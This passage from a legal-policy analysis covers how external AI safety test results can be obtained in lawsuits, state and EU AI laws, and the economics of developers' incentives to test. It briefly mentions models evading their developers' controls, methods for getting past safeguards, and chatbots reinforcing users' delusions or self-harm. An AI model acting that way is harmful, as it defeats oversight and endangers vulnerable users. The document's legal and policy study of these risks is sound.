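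### The same records in a lawsuit

A FOIA exemption lets the government refuse a request from a member of the public, but it doesn't create a privilege against discovery. Once the patient has sued, she can demand OpenAI's own copy of the centre's findings, and OpenAI can't refuse merely because NIST would have withheld them. Section 3710a restricts what the government discloses and doesn't make a developer's files immune from a court order. A court can protect trade secrets with a protective order.

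Under FOIA, a judge decides only whether an exemption applies, regardless of why the requester wants the record. When a party to a lawsuit seeks the record as evidence, the judge can weigh how much the party needs it. Some government privileges, including the one for deliberations before a decision, give way to a strong enough need.

If information is classified, the government can intervene in a private lawsuit and claim the *state secrets privilege*, which a plaintiff's need cannot overcome once a court accepts it. In the leading case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilian engineers killed in an Air Force bomber crash in Georgia sued the government and asked for the accident investigation report. The Supreme Court upheld the government's refusal to hand over the report, which the justices had not read. The report became public decades later. It described maintenance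 failures, and the families said it held no military secrets. The government could use the same privilege to keep a developer's copy of a classified test out of a case.

OpenAI might also have no useful copy of the findings, for example if the centre presented them in a meeting and left no documents. The patient would then need the centre's notes or a tester's testimony. Federal agencies have rules for such demands, known as *Touhy* regulations after *United States ex rel. Touhy v. Ragen* (1951). Roger Touhy, a prisoner in Illinois, wanted FBI records that he believed would prove his conviction was fraudulent. The Supreme Court held that an FBI agent could not be punished for obeying a Justice Department order not to produce them.

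The Commerce Department's regulations forbid NIST employees to testify or produce documents about their work without permission from the department's lawyers. The person asking must explain why the material is relevant and show that it is not reasonably available elsewhere. The patient should therefore ask OpenAI first and keep a record of what it could not supply.

If the Commerce Department refuses, her next step depends on which court is hearing her case. State courts can't enforce subpoenas against federal agencies, so a plaintiff in state court has to bring a separate federal lawsuit and prove that the refusal was unreasonable. Getting records is easier in California's federal courts, because the Ninth Circuit held in *Exxon Shipping Co. v. U.S. Department of the Interior* (1994) that an agency's regulations do not override the ordinary discovery rules in federal litigation. The patient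 would probably have to take the state-court route, because a Californian's injury claim against a company based in California normally belongs in state court. Soelberg's estate, whose case is in federal court, would have the easier route if the centre held anything relevant to it.

Letting the government test a model therefore adds little risk that journalists will obtain the results through FOIA. The larger risk is the developer's own copy, which exists because the centre has to tell the company about a flaw before the company can repair it. A company lawyer could reduce that risk by asking for oral briefings only, but the engineers would have less to work from, as happened at the hacked companies whose lawyers discouraged written reports.

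### The British institute's files

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so the UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to it. Anyone in the world can make a request. The department generally has 20 working days to answer, and it can refuse if finding the records would take more than 24 hours of staff time. A request for "all logs of GPT-6.2 Astra" could easily fail on that ground, so a narrow request for the final private report and the email in which UK AISI sent it to OpenAI is a better choice.

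Two security exemptions matter most. Section 23 covers anything that came from, or relates to, the intelligence agencies, and the department does not have to weigh the public interest before relying on it. These agencies include GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, which the National Cyber Security Centre is part of. A paper in which the two bodies discussed the Zero Energy results would therefore be very hard to obtain. Section 24 covers other information that must be kept secret to safeguard national security. The department must weigh the public interest before relying on this exemption, but a method for getting past a model's safeguards would probably stay secret for as long as it worked.

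Section 41 protects information that the department obtained from someone else, if that person could successfully sue for breach of confidence over its release. OpenAI's technical notes might well qualify. The institute's own findings are less likely to qualify, for the same reason as in the United States: the institute did not obtain them from OpenAI. In *Derry City Council v Information Commissioner* (2006), which concerned an airport's contract with the airline Ryanair, a tribunal held that the terms of an agreement between a public body and a company are not ordinarily information that one obtained from the other. By that reasoning, section 41 would not automatically cover the institute's access agreements with developers, though it could cover technical details in them.

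The department could still rely on section 43, which covers trade secrets and information whose release would harm, or would be likely to harm, someone's commercial interests. British law is most favourable to an injured person here, because the department must weigh the commercial harm against the public interest in disclosure. Evidence that a widely used model is dangerous would strongly favour disclosure. An American agency relying on Exemption 4 doesn't have to make that comparison. The requester can take a refusal to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator, and then to a tribunal.

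British law also has an exemption for unfinished research. Under section 22A, the department can withhold information from a continuing research programme if it intends to publish a report and early release would harm the programme or the people involved. This exemption is also subject to the public interest. The department could plausibly use it to withhold raw results a month before the institute publishes them, but much less plausibly to withhold a private report on a test that ended a year earlier.

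The Evidence (Proceedings in Other Jurisdictions) Act 1975 lets English courts order private evaluators to provide evidence for foreign cases, but it does not let them make orders that bind the Crown, which includes government departments. If the institute won't cooperate voluntarily, an American plaintiff can only make a freedom-of-information request or seek OpenAI's copy. In a case brought in England, the court can also order a department that is not a party to disclose particular documents. The government may object that disclosure would damage the public interest, but since *Conway v Rimmer* (1968) the judge, not the minister, has made the final decision.

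### Records that developers file with states

State AI laws create another set of government files, because they make large developers report certain dangers to officials. California's SB 53 takes three kinds of document out of the state's Public Records Act:

- reports of critical safety incidents, which go to the Office of Emergency Services
- summaries of a developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally
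- reports by employees who raise concerns under the law's whistleblower provisions

The second exemption matters most for findings about a model's hazards. Transluce can't publish results on OpenAI's internal-only models, and journalists can't use a California records request to get the company's own risk summaries for those models. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on incidents, but the information in it will be anonymized and aggregated. A reader might learn that several models had evaded their developers' controls, but not which developers made them.

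New York and Illinois have similar AI laws that take effect in January 2027. Even where an AI law has no special exemption, both states' general public-records laws let agencies withhold trade secrets and commercial information whose release would harm a company's competitive position. Developers will probably mark their filings as containing such information.

California's Public Records Act expressly leaves litigants' discovery rights unchanged. A plaintiff whose request to the Office of Emergency Services fails can still ask the developer for the report it filed and the test results behind it. The office could resist handing over its own copy by claiming the state's privilege for official information, which protects material that officials received in confidence when the need for secrecy outweighs the need for disclosure. That privilege belongs to the government, so the developer can't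 claim it.

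## European and US state laws that require testing or disclosure

Nearly all the external tests described so far were voluntary, but laws in the EU and three American states require the largest developers to test their models or publish how they test them. Most American claims depend on what a developer knew or should have known. A separate European law that applies from 9 December 2026 makes developers pay for injuries from defective models regardless of what they knew.

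### What the new directive covers

The liability law is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. It replaces a 1985 directive and requires each member state to pass its own matching law. It covers products that reach the EU market, or first go into use there, after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, which the EU corrected in May.

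Software is now a product in the EU even if it runs in the cloud, so OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service would probably fail there. The recitals of the EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which are explanatory paragraphs that guide judges, treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer but also say that information is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice had already taken this view in *VI v Krone* (2021), when it held that bad advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer could compare a chatbot's answer to that advice. The claimant would reply, as Megan Garcia did in Florida, that her complaint concerns a design feature, not words.

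A model already on sale stays under the old rules. But an update can make it a new product if the update changes the model's performance or purpose in a way the developer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new danger or increases an existing one. Developers update their models often, so this test will probably lead to many legal disputes.

A model is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The developer's knowledge of the defect is irrelevant, as it is under California's consumer expectations test. Courts must consider foreseeable use, including predictable misuse by children. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a developer that describes a dangerous flaw in its system card is still liable for it, and the claimant can use the description as evidence.

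One finding may help many claimants. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), a pacemaker manufacturer had found through its own quality control that a seal could fail and drain the battery early. The Court of Justice held that a court could treat every pacemaker in the affected group as defective without proof that a particular one was faulty. The recitals adopt this rule for products in the same series. The rule suits AI well because everyone who uses a given version of a model gets the same software.

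Only individuals, not companies, can claim. They can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used solely for work, and the loss of private data. A third party's part in the harm does not reduce what the manufacturer owes. In the invented hospital case, a California jury could reduce what OpenAI owed by assigning some of the blame to the criminal and the hospital, while a European court that found the model defective could make OpenAI pay for all the harm.

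### Countries that missed the deadline

*EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished passing their laws to implement the directive. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken only early steps, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no known progress. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, on 8 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Austria's justice ministry had published a draft, but as of 4 December the government had not sent parliament a bill.

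These delays matter because a person can't normally enforce a directive against a company until the national law exists. In *Faccini Dori* (1994), an Italian woman tried to cancel a contract for an English course. An EU directive provided for that right, but Italy had not yet implemented it, and the Court of Justice held that she could not rely on it against the seller. National judges must still read their existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. Under *Francovich* (1991), someone harmed by a country's failure to implement a directive on time may be able to claim compensation from the state.

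The national laws will also differ somewhat. Finland, for instance, does not let manufacturers argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make it easier for claimants to use the rule on technical complexity, though Reed Smith questions whether the directive allows this.

### Asking a court for an external report

Suppose an external tester tells a developer in a private report in January 2027 that its chatbot's safeguards weaken in long conversations and that the chatbot starts to agree with users' delusions. The developer releases the chatbot in Germany a month later. That summer, after weeks of talking to it, a teacher in Munich becomes convinced that his neighbours are poisoning him. He spends two months in a psychiatric hospital, sues the developer in a German court, and asks for the tester's report.

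German courts have traditionally given each side little access to the other's files. Article 9 of the directive changes this for product claims, on several conditions:

1. **He has already sued for compensation.** The directive leaves any access to documents before a lawsuit to national law.
2. **His claim is plausible.** He needs some facts and evidence, such as his chat logs and medical records, but he does not have to prove the defect yet.
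3. **The report is relevant and the developer has it.** National law decides how precisely he must identify it. If the system card names the tester, his task is much easier.
4. **Disclosure is necessary and proportionate.** A request for every safety document the company holds would probably fail. A request for outside reports on how this version behaves in long conversations has a good chance.

The developer will probably object that the report contains trade secrets. The judge must weigh that interest but can still order disclosure, and can protect the secrets by limiting who reads the report or attends the hearing, or by allowing redactions. German business groups wanted more protection. DIHK's *Stellungnahme Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a position paper from the national chamber of commerce, argued that the disclosure rules contradict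 basic principles of German civil procedure. It also complained that companies would have to produce elaborate documentation to protect themselves against speculative requests. American lawyers told breach investigators to do the opposite, though the chamber was only predicting how companies would respond.

Legal privilege still applies, but its scope depends on national law. Reed Smith warns that communications with in-house lawyers are not privileged in many EU countries. An email in which an in-house lawyer advises against a deeper test might therefore be protected from disclosure in California but not in parts of Europe.

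If the developer refuses to hand over the report despite the judge's order, the court must presume that the model was defective. The developer can try to rebut this, perhaps with other tests, but a judge would wonder why it was withholding this one. The teacher still has to prove that the defect caused his illness. However, the directive also requires courts to presume causation when a product's defectiveness "has been established" and the harm is typical of that defect. Courts have not yet decided whether a presumed defect counts as established.

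A developer with a very damaging report might still refuse to disclose it. It would lose one case because of the presumption, but the report could help hundreds of other claimants, including Americans seeking punitive damages. The directive lets countries add their own penalties for refusal, but if those penalties are light, some companies may decide that losing the case is cheaper than disclosing the report.

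| What the developer does | How the teacher can prove a defect | What he still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hands over the report | The report is direct evidence | Proof that the tested version behaved like the public one; causation |
| Refuses a court order | The court presumes a defect | An answer to any rebuttal; causation |
| Never tested the model | The court may presume a defect because the case is technically complex | Evidence that a defect is likely; causation |

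The last row matters most to a company that is thinking of not testing. Under Article 9, a judge can make the developer compile existing data into a readable document but cannot order a new test. The court also cannot presume a defect just because no report exists. The teacher would have to rely on a separate rule for cases in which technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. He would then need to show only that the model was *likely* to be defective, a much lower standard in Germany, where judges normally have to be firmly convinced. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity, and under them a claimant should not have to explain how an AI system works.

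Article 9 applies only to the parties to the lawsuit, so the teacher can't use it to get the tester's copy. Section 1782 of title 28 of the US Code lets a federal judge order someone in the district to produce evidence for a foreign case, so the teacher could apply to a federal court in California if the tester is based there, as METR is. In *Intel v. Advanced Micro Devices* (2004), the US Supreme Court held that the applicant does not have to show that the foreign court could have obtained the same documents. The judge may still refuse, especially if the request looks like an attempt to avoid the foreign court's own rules.

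### The defence that nobody could have known

In most EU countries, a developer can avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge accessible, not by what the company itself knew. A developer therefore cannot rely on its own ignorance if a known kind of test would have exposed the defect.

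The meaning of "accessible" is open to some dispute. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), an adviser to the Court of Justice gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes a discovery in a local Chinese-language journal, which a European manufacturer could hardly be expected to read. By the same reasoning, a published paper on jailbreaks would count against every developer, while a confidential report to one developer might not count against its rivals. The developer that received the Munich report could not use the defence, because a tester had already discovered the flaw.

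A finding that arrives after release can also defeat the defence. The directive treats a product as within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, which for a hosted model means until the developer retires it. The recitals apply the knowledge test to that whole period, but the article refers to knowledge at release "or" during the period of control, so developers will no doubt argue that they can choose the earlier date.

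The UK is not bound by the new directive and still uses its Consumer Protection Act 1987, which is based on the old one. Its courts have been strict about this defence. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), 114 people had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The blood authorities knew that some bags were infected but could not tell which, and the High Court held that the defence was unavailable once the risk was known. By that reasoning, a developer that knows its model sometimes encourages delusions could not use the defence just because it was unable to predict which conversation would go wrong. But the Act covers "goods", and it is doubtful whether that includes an online chatbot.

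### External evaluation under the EU's code of practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate the most powerful models, those that pose "systemic risk". Developers must red team these models and document the results. The Product Liability Directive does not require anyone to test a model.

A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 explains how developers can comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused. Companies that sign agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks. A developer can skip this testing if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched for a qualified evaluator early enough and could not find one. It must then justify this in its report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

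The code also requires developers to give the AI Office any available reports from external evaluators, subject to confidentiality, and to keep their documentation for at least ten years. The directive generally ends a claimant's right to compensation ten years after the product reached the market, so the records should usually last as long as the risk of a claim.

The code concentrates on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Zero Energy test would easily fit within these, but a test of how a chatbot treats one delusional teacher probably would not. However, the code also tells developers to look for other large risks to public health and safety. In the Munich example, the report most likely exists only because the developer chose to commission it.

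A developer that ignores Article 55 could make a claimant's case easier, because the directive requires courts to presume a defect if a product fails a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. A stroke patient in a European hospital could argue that a skipped cyber evaluation was such a failure. The developer would answer that Article 55 regulates how it manages risk to society and does not set a safety standard for the product. No court has ruled on this. Breaking the code alone would not trigger the presumption, because the code is not mandatory.

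### The three state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. All three use much the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents.

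SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors and to state in its report on each model how much they were involved, but it does not require an external test. A developer could apparently comply by reporting little or no outside involvement. But it must follow any framework it has published. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a private test report that contradicts a public assurance could be evidence of a violation.

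The rule on redactions may be the most useful to plaintiffs. A developer that redacts a published document must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so a plaintiff could still get that version through discovery.

From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent third party to audit them every year, a duty with "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and a summary and a redacted report must be public within 30 days, according to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft.

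According to the law firm Akerman, auditors check whether developers are following their own stated protocols. They do not test the model, so an audit could reveal that a developer skipped a test it had promised, but would not normally reveal that a test was too easy. Akerman compares the law to securities regulation, which makes companies disclose risks and leaves buyers to judge them.

| Law | Role of outsiders | Who enforces it | Can an injured person sue under it? |
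|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developer discloses how far outside assessors were involved | Attorney general | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Similar to California | Attorney general | No |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Annual compliance audit from 2028 | Attorney general | No |

The Illinois law "clarifies that no private right of action is created", according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. But a statute that creates no new right to sue doesn't usually take away existing ones, so injured people can still bring ordinary claims for negligence and defective products.

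The nonprofits suing the five developers might also try to base a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law on violations of SB 53. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let customers base an Unfair Competition Law claim on a federal banking statute, even though Congress had repealed the right to sue under the statute itself. The developers would point out that only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties, and the nonprofits would reply that they want an injunction instead.

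### Breach of a statute as proof of negligence

Someone who can't sue under a statute may still use a breach of it as evidence of negligence. The rule is often called *negligence per se*, and California, New York and Illinois apply it differently. In California, section 669 of the Evidence Code presumes that a defendant was negligent if it broke a law, the breach caused the injury, the law was designed to prevent that kind of event, and the victim was someone the law was meant to protect. The defendant can rebut this by showing that it did what a sensible person trying to obey the law would have done. In New York, breaking a state statute that imposes a specific duty generally establishes negligence, as the state's highest court explained in *Elliott v. City of New York* (2001). Illinois treats the breach of a safety statute as evidence of negligence, which a defendant can overcome by showing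 that it acted reasonably.

Most injured people will struggle to use the AI laws this way. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The stroke patient in the hospital case could argue that the attack was a small example of the harm the legislature wanted to prevent. OpenAI would answer that the legislature wrote the law for disasters. Adam Raine's parents would struggle even more, because a chatbot's conversations with one suicidal teenager are nothing like the incidents the statute describes.

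A plaintiff must also prove that the violation caused her injury, which she cannot do if the developer only published its framework late. She has a better case if the developer skipped a particular test it had promised, but she must still prove that the test would have exposed the flaw and that the developer would then have fixed it. The same speculation makes it hard to sue a company that never tested its model.

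She may not need negligence per se. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a crash involving a police car, the California Supreme Court held that jurors could consider the police department's own safety rules as evidence of what reasonable care required. A published framework could be used as evidence in the same way, even in a case about one person. The jury could still decide that the framework required more than ordinary care.

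Obeying these laws is not a complete defence. American courts usually treat a safety statute as a minimum standard, so a developer that passes an audit under Illinois law could still be negligent if a reasonable company would have done more.

### Staying ignorant and testing narrowly

A large developer is now unlikely to remain wholly ignorant of its models' catastrophic risks. The EU AI Act requires it to test its models and, if no outsider has tested them, to explain why to the AI Office. The US state laws are weaker, but they require large developers to publish a safety framework, and publishing one that included no testing would be embarrassing. Most of the state requirements don't apply to developers below a revenue threshold.

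Developers can still choose whether to test for everyday injuries. No law described here clearly requires a developer to test how its chatbot behaves with a suicidal or delusional user over several weeks. Under the directive, ignorance is no excuse in Europe, but a developer that has not tested still has no damaging report to hand over. The lack of a report now helps the developer less there. Most EU countries do not award punitive damages, so proof of actual knowledge adds less to a claim than it does in California, and the rule on technical complexity helps claimants who have no report.

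Narrow testing is the more serious danger. SB 53 and SB 315 require a developer to keep the promises in its own framework, so a cautious lawyer will want those promises to be short and vague. A promise such as "We evaluate cyber risks before release" is easy to keep, while an auditor could find that the developer fell short of "Outside experts will spend 200 hours attacking the safeguards on the version we release."

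When companies know exactly what a test will measure, they can improve only what it measures, as some carmakers did. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group that rates cars, began crashing the driver's side front corner of cars into a barrier, and manufacturers strengthened their designs. In 2016 the institute tried the same crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had all earned its top rating for the driver's side. Only one would have earned that rating for the passenger side. The test had made drivers safer, but most of the manufacturers had not given passengers the same protection. The institute then started rating the passenger side too.

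GPT-4o did much better on single prompts about self-harm than in longer conversations, which suggests that single-prompt tests can miss problems that appear in longer conversations. If a framework had promised only the single-prompt test, an audit of compliance with it would have found no problems.

Liability law gives developers a reason to test more thoroughly. A developer that passes a narrow test can still lose in a Munich court if a better test was already known, and *Borel* lets an American plaintiff argue that the danger called for more research. But those judgments come years after release, while an auditor checks the developer's framework every year. A company lawyer who wants to avoid bad findings no longer has to advise against testing and can instead keep difficult tests out of the framework.

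## Legal shields for test results: environmental audits and AI proposals

Some lawmakers have tried to get companies to look harder for problems by protecting them from the legal consequences of what they find. Starting in 1993, many American states let companies keep their environmental audits secret, or waived fines for violations that companies found and reported themselves. Similar proposals in 2025 sought to protect AI developers from lawsuits if they accepted outside checks. Whether such protection helps depends on what a developer stands to lose by not testing, and economists have a fairly simple way to work that out.

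### When it pays not to test

The invented hospital case involved a safeguard that costs $2 million and an attack that costs everyone it affects $500 million. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a flaw. The risk of the attack is 1% with the flaw and zero without it. A $200,000 test will reveal whether the model has the flaw.

A developer that tests always pays the $200,000, and one time in ten it also has to buy the safeguard, so it spends $400,000 on average. If it doesn't test, the expected harm is 10% × 1% × $500 million, or $500,000. Buying the safeguard without testing would cost $2 million, which is far too much for a flaw that probably doesn't exist. Testing is the cheapest course for society as a whole, but it is not always the cheapest for the developer:

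| What the developer has to pay for | Average cost if it tests | Average cost if it doesn't | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only harm from hazards it actually knew about | $0.4m | $0 | No |
| All the harm its model causes | $0.4m | $0.5m | Yes |
| Harm that a test would have prevented, if courts always catch the failure to test | $0.4m | $0.5m | Yes |
| The same, if courts catch the failure half the time | $0.4m | $0.25m | No |

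A developer that is liable only for what it knew saves $400,000 by staying ignorant, and strangers bear the $500,000 of expected harm. Shavell (1992) analysed this choice in general terms in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*. According to *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014), he showed that strict liability leads companies to learn the right amount about their risks, while the result under negligence depends on the details of the rule. Under the version Shavell called "complete" negligence, a company is negligent if it fails to learn about a risk, however careful it was otherwise. The duty to test in *Borel* comes close to this rule.

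Real courts miss some failures to test. If *q* is the chance that a court catches one, not testing costs the developer *q* × $500,000, so it will test only if:

q > $400,000 ÷ $500,000 = 0.8

An 80% chance is a lot to expect from the courts, because it is hard to prove what a test nobody ran would have found. Courts also have trouble judging the quality of a test. Shavell (2005) points out in *Liability for Accidents* that a negligence standard can't control conduct that courts can't observe, such as how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. A court can see that a developer ran a test, but it will struggle to tell how hard the testers tried. Strict liability avoids this problem because the developer pays for the harm regardless of how much of its conduct the court can observe.

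The usual economic remedy for a low *q* is to raise the damages. If courts caught half of the failures, damages of just over 1.6 times the harm would be enough to make this developer test. But punitive damages are easiest to win against a developer that ran the test, read the result and released the model anyway, so in most cases the extra damages fall on companies that tested. A jury might also punish a company that skipped the test to avoid knowing the result, if the plaintiff could prove that motive.

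The example generously assumes that the safeguard works every time and that victims recover their whole loss. If the safeguard stopped fewer than 80% of attacks, testing would cost more than it saved, even for a developer that paid for all the harm. If victims recovered less than 80% of their loss, because some never sued or the developer ran out of money, even strict liability would not make this developer test. If the test cost only $50,000, the developer would test whenever *q* was above 0.5.

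Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that insurance can make a company better off not knowing how dangerous it is, even under strict liability. For example, a fully insured developer that hasn't tested might pay a steady premium of $500,000. If it tests, it has a 90% chance of spending only $200,000 but a 10% chance of spending $2.2 million. The average is lower, but a small company might still prefer the steady premium. Bajtelsmit and Thistle call the risk of a much larger bill after testing "classification risk". They also show that insurers can fix the problem with a policy that spreads the cost of precautions across all customers and gives a rebate to those who discover that they are dangerous and take more care. The problem probably matters little to OpenAI or Google, which could absorb an unexpected $2 million bill.

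### Making companies publish what they find

Forcing companies to publish their test results can reduce the number of tests they run. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models companies that can pay to learn how risky their products are. Customers buy less of a product they think is dangerous. If disclosure is voluntary, a company with a bad result can stay silent, and customers can't distinguish it from one that never tested.

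Suppose, for example, that a model is equally likely to be safe or risky. Its developer earns $12 million if it proves the model safe and $6 million if customers learn that the model is risky.

- **Developers must publish every result.** Customers assume that a silent developer has not tested, and it earns $8 million. Testing raises the developer's average earnings to $9 million, so it will pay up to $1 million for a test.
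- **Developers may keep results secret.** Customers are more suspicious of silence, so a silent developer earns only $7.5 million. But a developer that tests earns $12 million half the time and, by hiding the bad result, $7.5 million the other half. The average is $9.75 million, so it will pay up to $2.25 million for a test.

A test that costs $2 million would therefore happen only if the developer could hide a bad result. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, because mandatory disclosure makes the tests that companies run more useful, while voluntary disclosure leads companies to run more tests. The same is true under negligence in their model, because companies take enough care to avoid liability and customers still bear the remaining risk. Under strict liability the two rules have the same effect, since customers know they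 will be compensated and don't need the information.

The model is about customers, so it applies less to people like the stroke patient, who never chose the product. A developer that hides a bad result from customers may still have to hand it over in discovery, so hiding it is less valuable in practice than in the model.

Polinsky and Shavell add that mandatory disclosure would clearly be better if the government could also require the right tests, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do this. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider who weighs 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. They require mattress makers to test against a flame for 30 minutes, but not to check whether the smoke is toxic. An AI law that required publication and named a few tests would leave similar gaps.

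### Rane's foreseeability paradox

In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, a 2026 draft article, Rane raises a similar worry about AI. She argues that ordinary people can't predict how an AI system will fail, because it sounds human but doesn't fail in human ways. Only the developer has the access, money and skill to find out, but it has the least reason to look. If courts ask whether harm was foreseeable, a developer that never investigated can say it wasn't.

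Her solution is for courts to presume that AI behaves unpredictably and that nobody should use it for decisions that could seriously hurt someone. A developer could rebut these presumptions with published studies of its model's behaviour, tests by independent outsiders on a realistic range of uses "without sugar-coating or obfuscation", and data that others can check. In the earlier example, this raises *q*, because a developer with no tests would have nothing to rebut the presumptions with. Her proposal resembles the European rule that lets a court presume a defect in a technically complex product.

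Rane would offer developers a safe harbour only in "extraordinary or low-risk cases". She mostly wants to make ignorance expensive.

Rane's argument has some weaknesses. The makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all publish tests of how their systems could go wrong in system cards or model cards, though Rane writes that they publish none. Many of the findings in the lawsuits against OpenAI come from such tests. Under existing law, sharing bad results could well make a developer more responsible for later accidents, whereas Rane expects it to become less responsible because it has made the danger easier to foresee. A car company that publishes data showing that its self-driving system misses some pedestrians has given every injured pedestrian proof of what it knew. Developers also have ordinary business reasons to test, such as keeping customers and avoiding scandals, which Rane leaves out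 when she claims that they have little reason to look for problems.

She is more convincing about how hard it is to get information from an unwilling company. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a suit over a fatal crash in Florida, Tesla long maintained that it did not have data showing the cause, until a forensic expert hired by the plaintiffs recovered it. In 2025 a jury set the damages at $329 million, with Tesla responsible for about $243 million. But the car had recorded that data automatically, whereas test results exist only if someone runs the test.

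### Secret audits and lighter fines

An environmental audit is a company's own check of whether its plants obey pollution law. By the early 1990s, companies were complaining that prosecutors and neighbours could use the violations listed in an honest audit against them. Company lawyers now have a similar worry about red-team reports. Oregon passed the first law to protect audits in 1993, and more than twenty states eventually had one.

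The laws used two kinds of protection, and many states combined them. An *audit privilege* keeps the audit report out of court. Unlike the privileges that hacked companies tried to use, it comes from a statute and doesn't require a lawyer to be involved. An *audit immunity* law leaves the report available but waives or reduces the government's penalties if the company promptly reports a violation and fixes it.

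Privilege and immunity laws affect an injured person differently. If a leaking tank made a neighbour sick, a privilege law could keep the best evidence against the company, its own audit, out of court. A typical immunity law would spare the company the state's fine, but the neighbour could still sue for damages and use the audit to prove what the company knew.

A judge can lift Oregon's audit privilege if the audit found a violation and the company did not promptly start to fix it. A similar law for AI would protect a developer that repaired a flaw after an external test, but not one that learned of the flaw and launched the model unchanged.

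The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed the privilege laws and pressed states to narrow them. Texas, for example, removed its protections in criminal cases in 1997. The EPA preferred to offer lighter penalties instead. Under the Audit Policy it adopted in 1995, a company that finds a violation through systematic auditing, reports it quickly, corrects it and meets several other conditions pays no penalty for the seriousness of the violation. The EPA can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the law. The policy does not cover violations that caused serious actual harm, which are the kind an injured person would sue over.

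### What the protections changed

The studies have to compare companies and states that already differed in other ways, because states did not adopt audit laws at random. Most also measure how often companies reported violations, because regulators have records of those reports but not of audits that companies kept private.

The evidence that secrecy encourages companies to audit is weak. In 1998 the National Conference of State Legislatures published a telephone survey of manufacturing plants in states with and without audit laws, which found that the laws had no significant effect on how much the plants audited. The EPA cited this result in 2000 when it argued against audit privileges. The survey could have missed a small effect, because companies were describing their own behaviour and some of the laws were only a few years old. But many companies had good reasons to audit without special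 protection. In a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, more than 90% of the companies that audited said they did so partly to find violations before government inspectors did.

Lighter penalties have better support. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) examined companies' disclosures under the EPA's Audit Policy and found that a facility was more likely to report its own violations if its state gave it immunity for them, or if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against it. The study does not show whether immunity led companies to look for more violations or only to report more of those they already knew about. States that passed immunity laws may also have been friendlier to business in other ways.

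Sarah Stafford, an economist at the College of William & Mary, found another incentive for companies to report their own violations. In *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (2007), she compared disclosures with hazardous waste inspections and found that facilities that reported themselves were less likely to be inspected later. Those with poor records benefited most. She warned that companies might therefore report strategically to avoid inspections. But Toffel and Short found in a 2011 study that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves did improve their compliance, which gave regulators some justification for inspecting them less.

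By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed violations at more than 2,700 facilities, which the EPA considered a success. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared those violations with the ones the EPA had found through ordinary enforcement, and concluded that the typical self-reported violation was relatively minor. Companies may be willing to report late paperwork but not a serious leak. If AI developers behaved the same way, a reporting scheme would collect many small jailbreaks and few findings that could delay a launch.

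The evidence that the audits themselves improved compliance is also mixed. Khanna and Widyawati (2011) linked self-auditing to better compliance with the Clean Air Act at facilities owned by S&P 500 companies. Evans, Liu and Stafford (2011) found that audits had no significant long-run effect on hazardous waste compliance among Michigan manufacturers. The two studies covered different laws and different kinds of company, and well-run companies may both audit more and pollute less.

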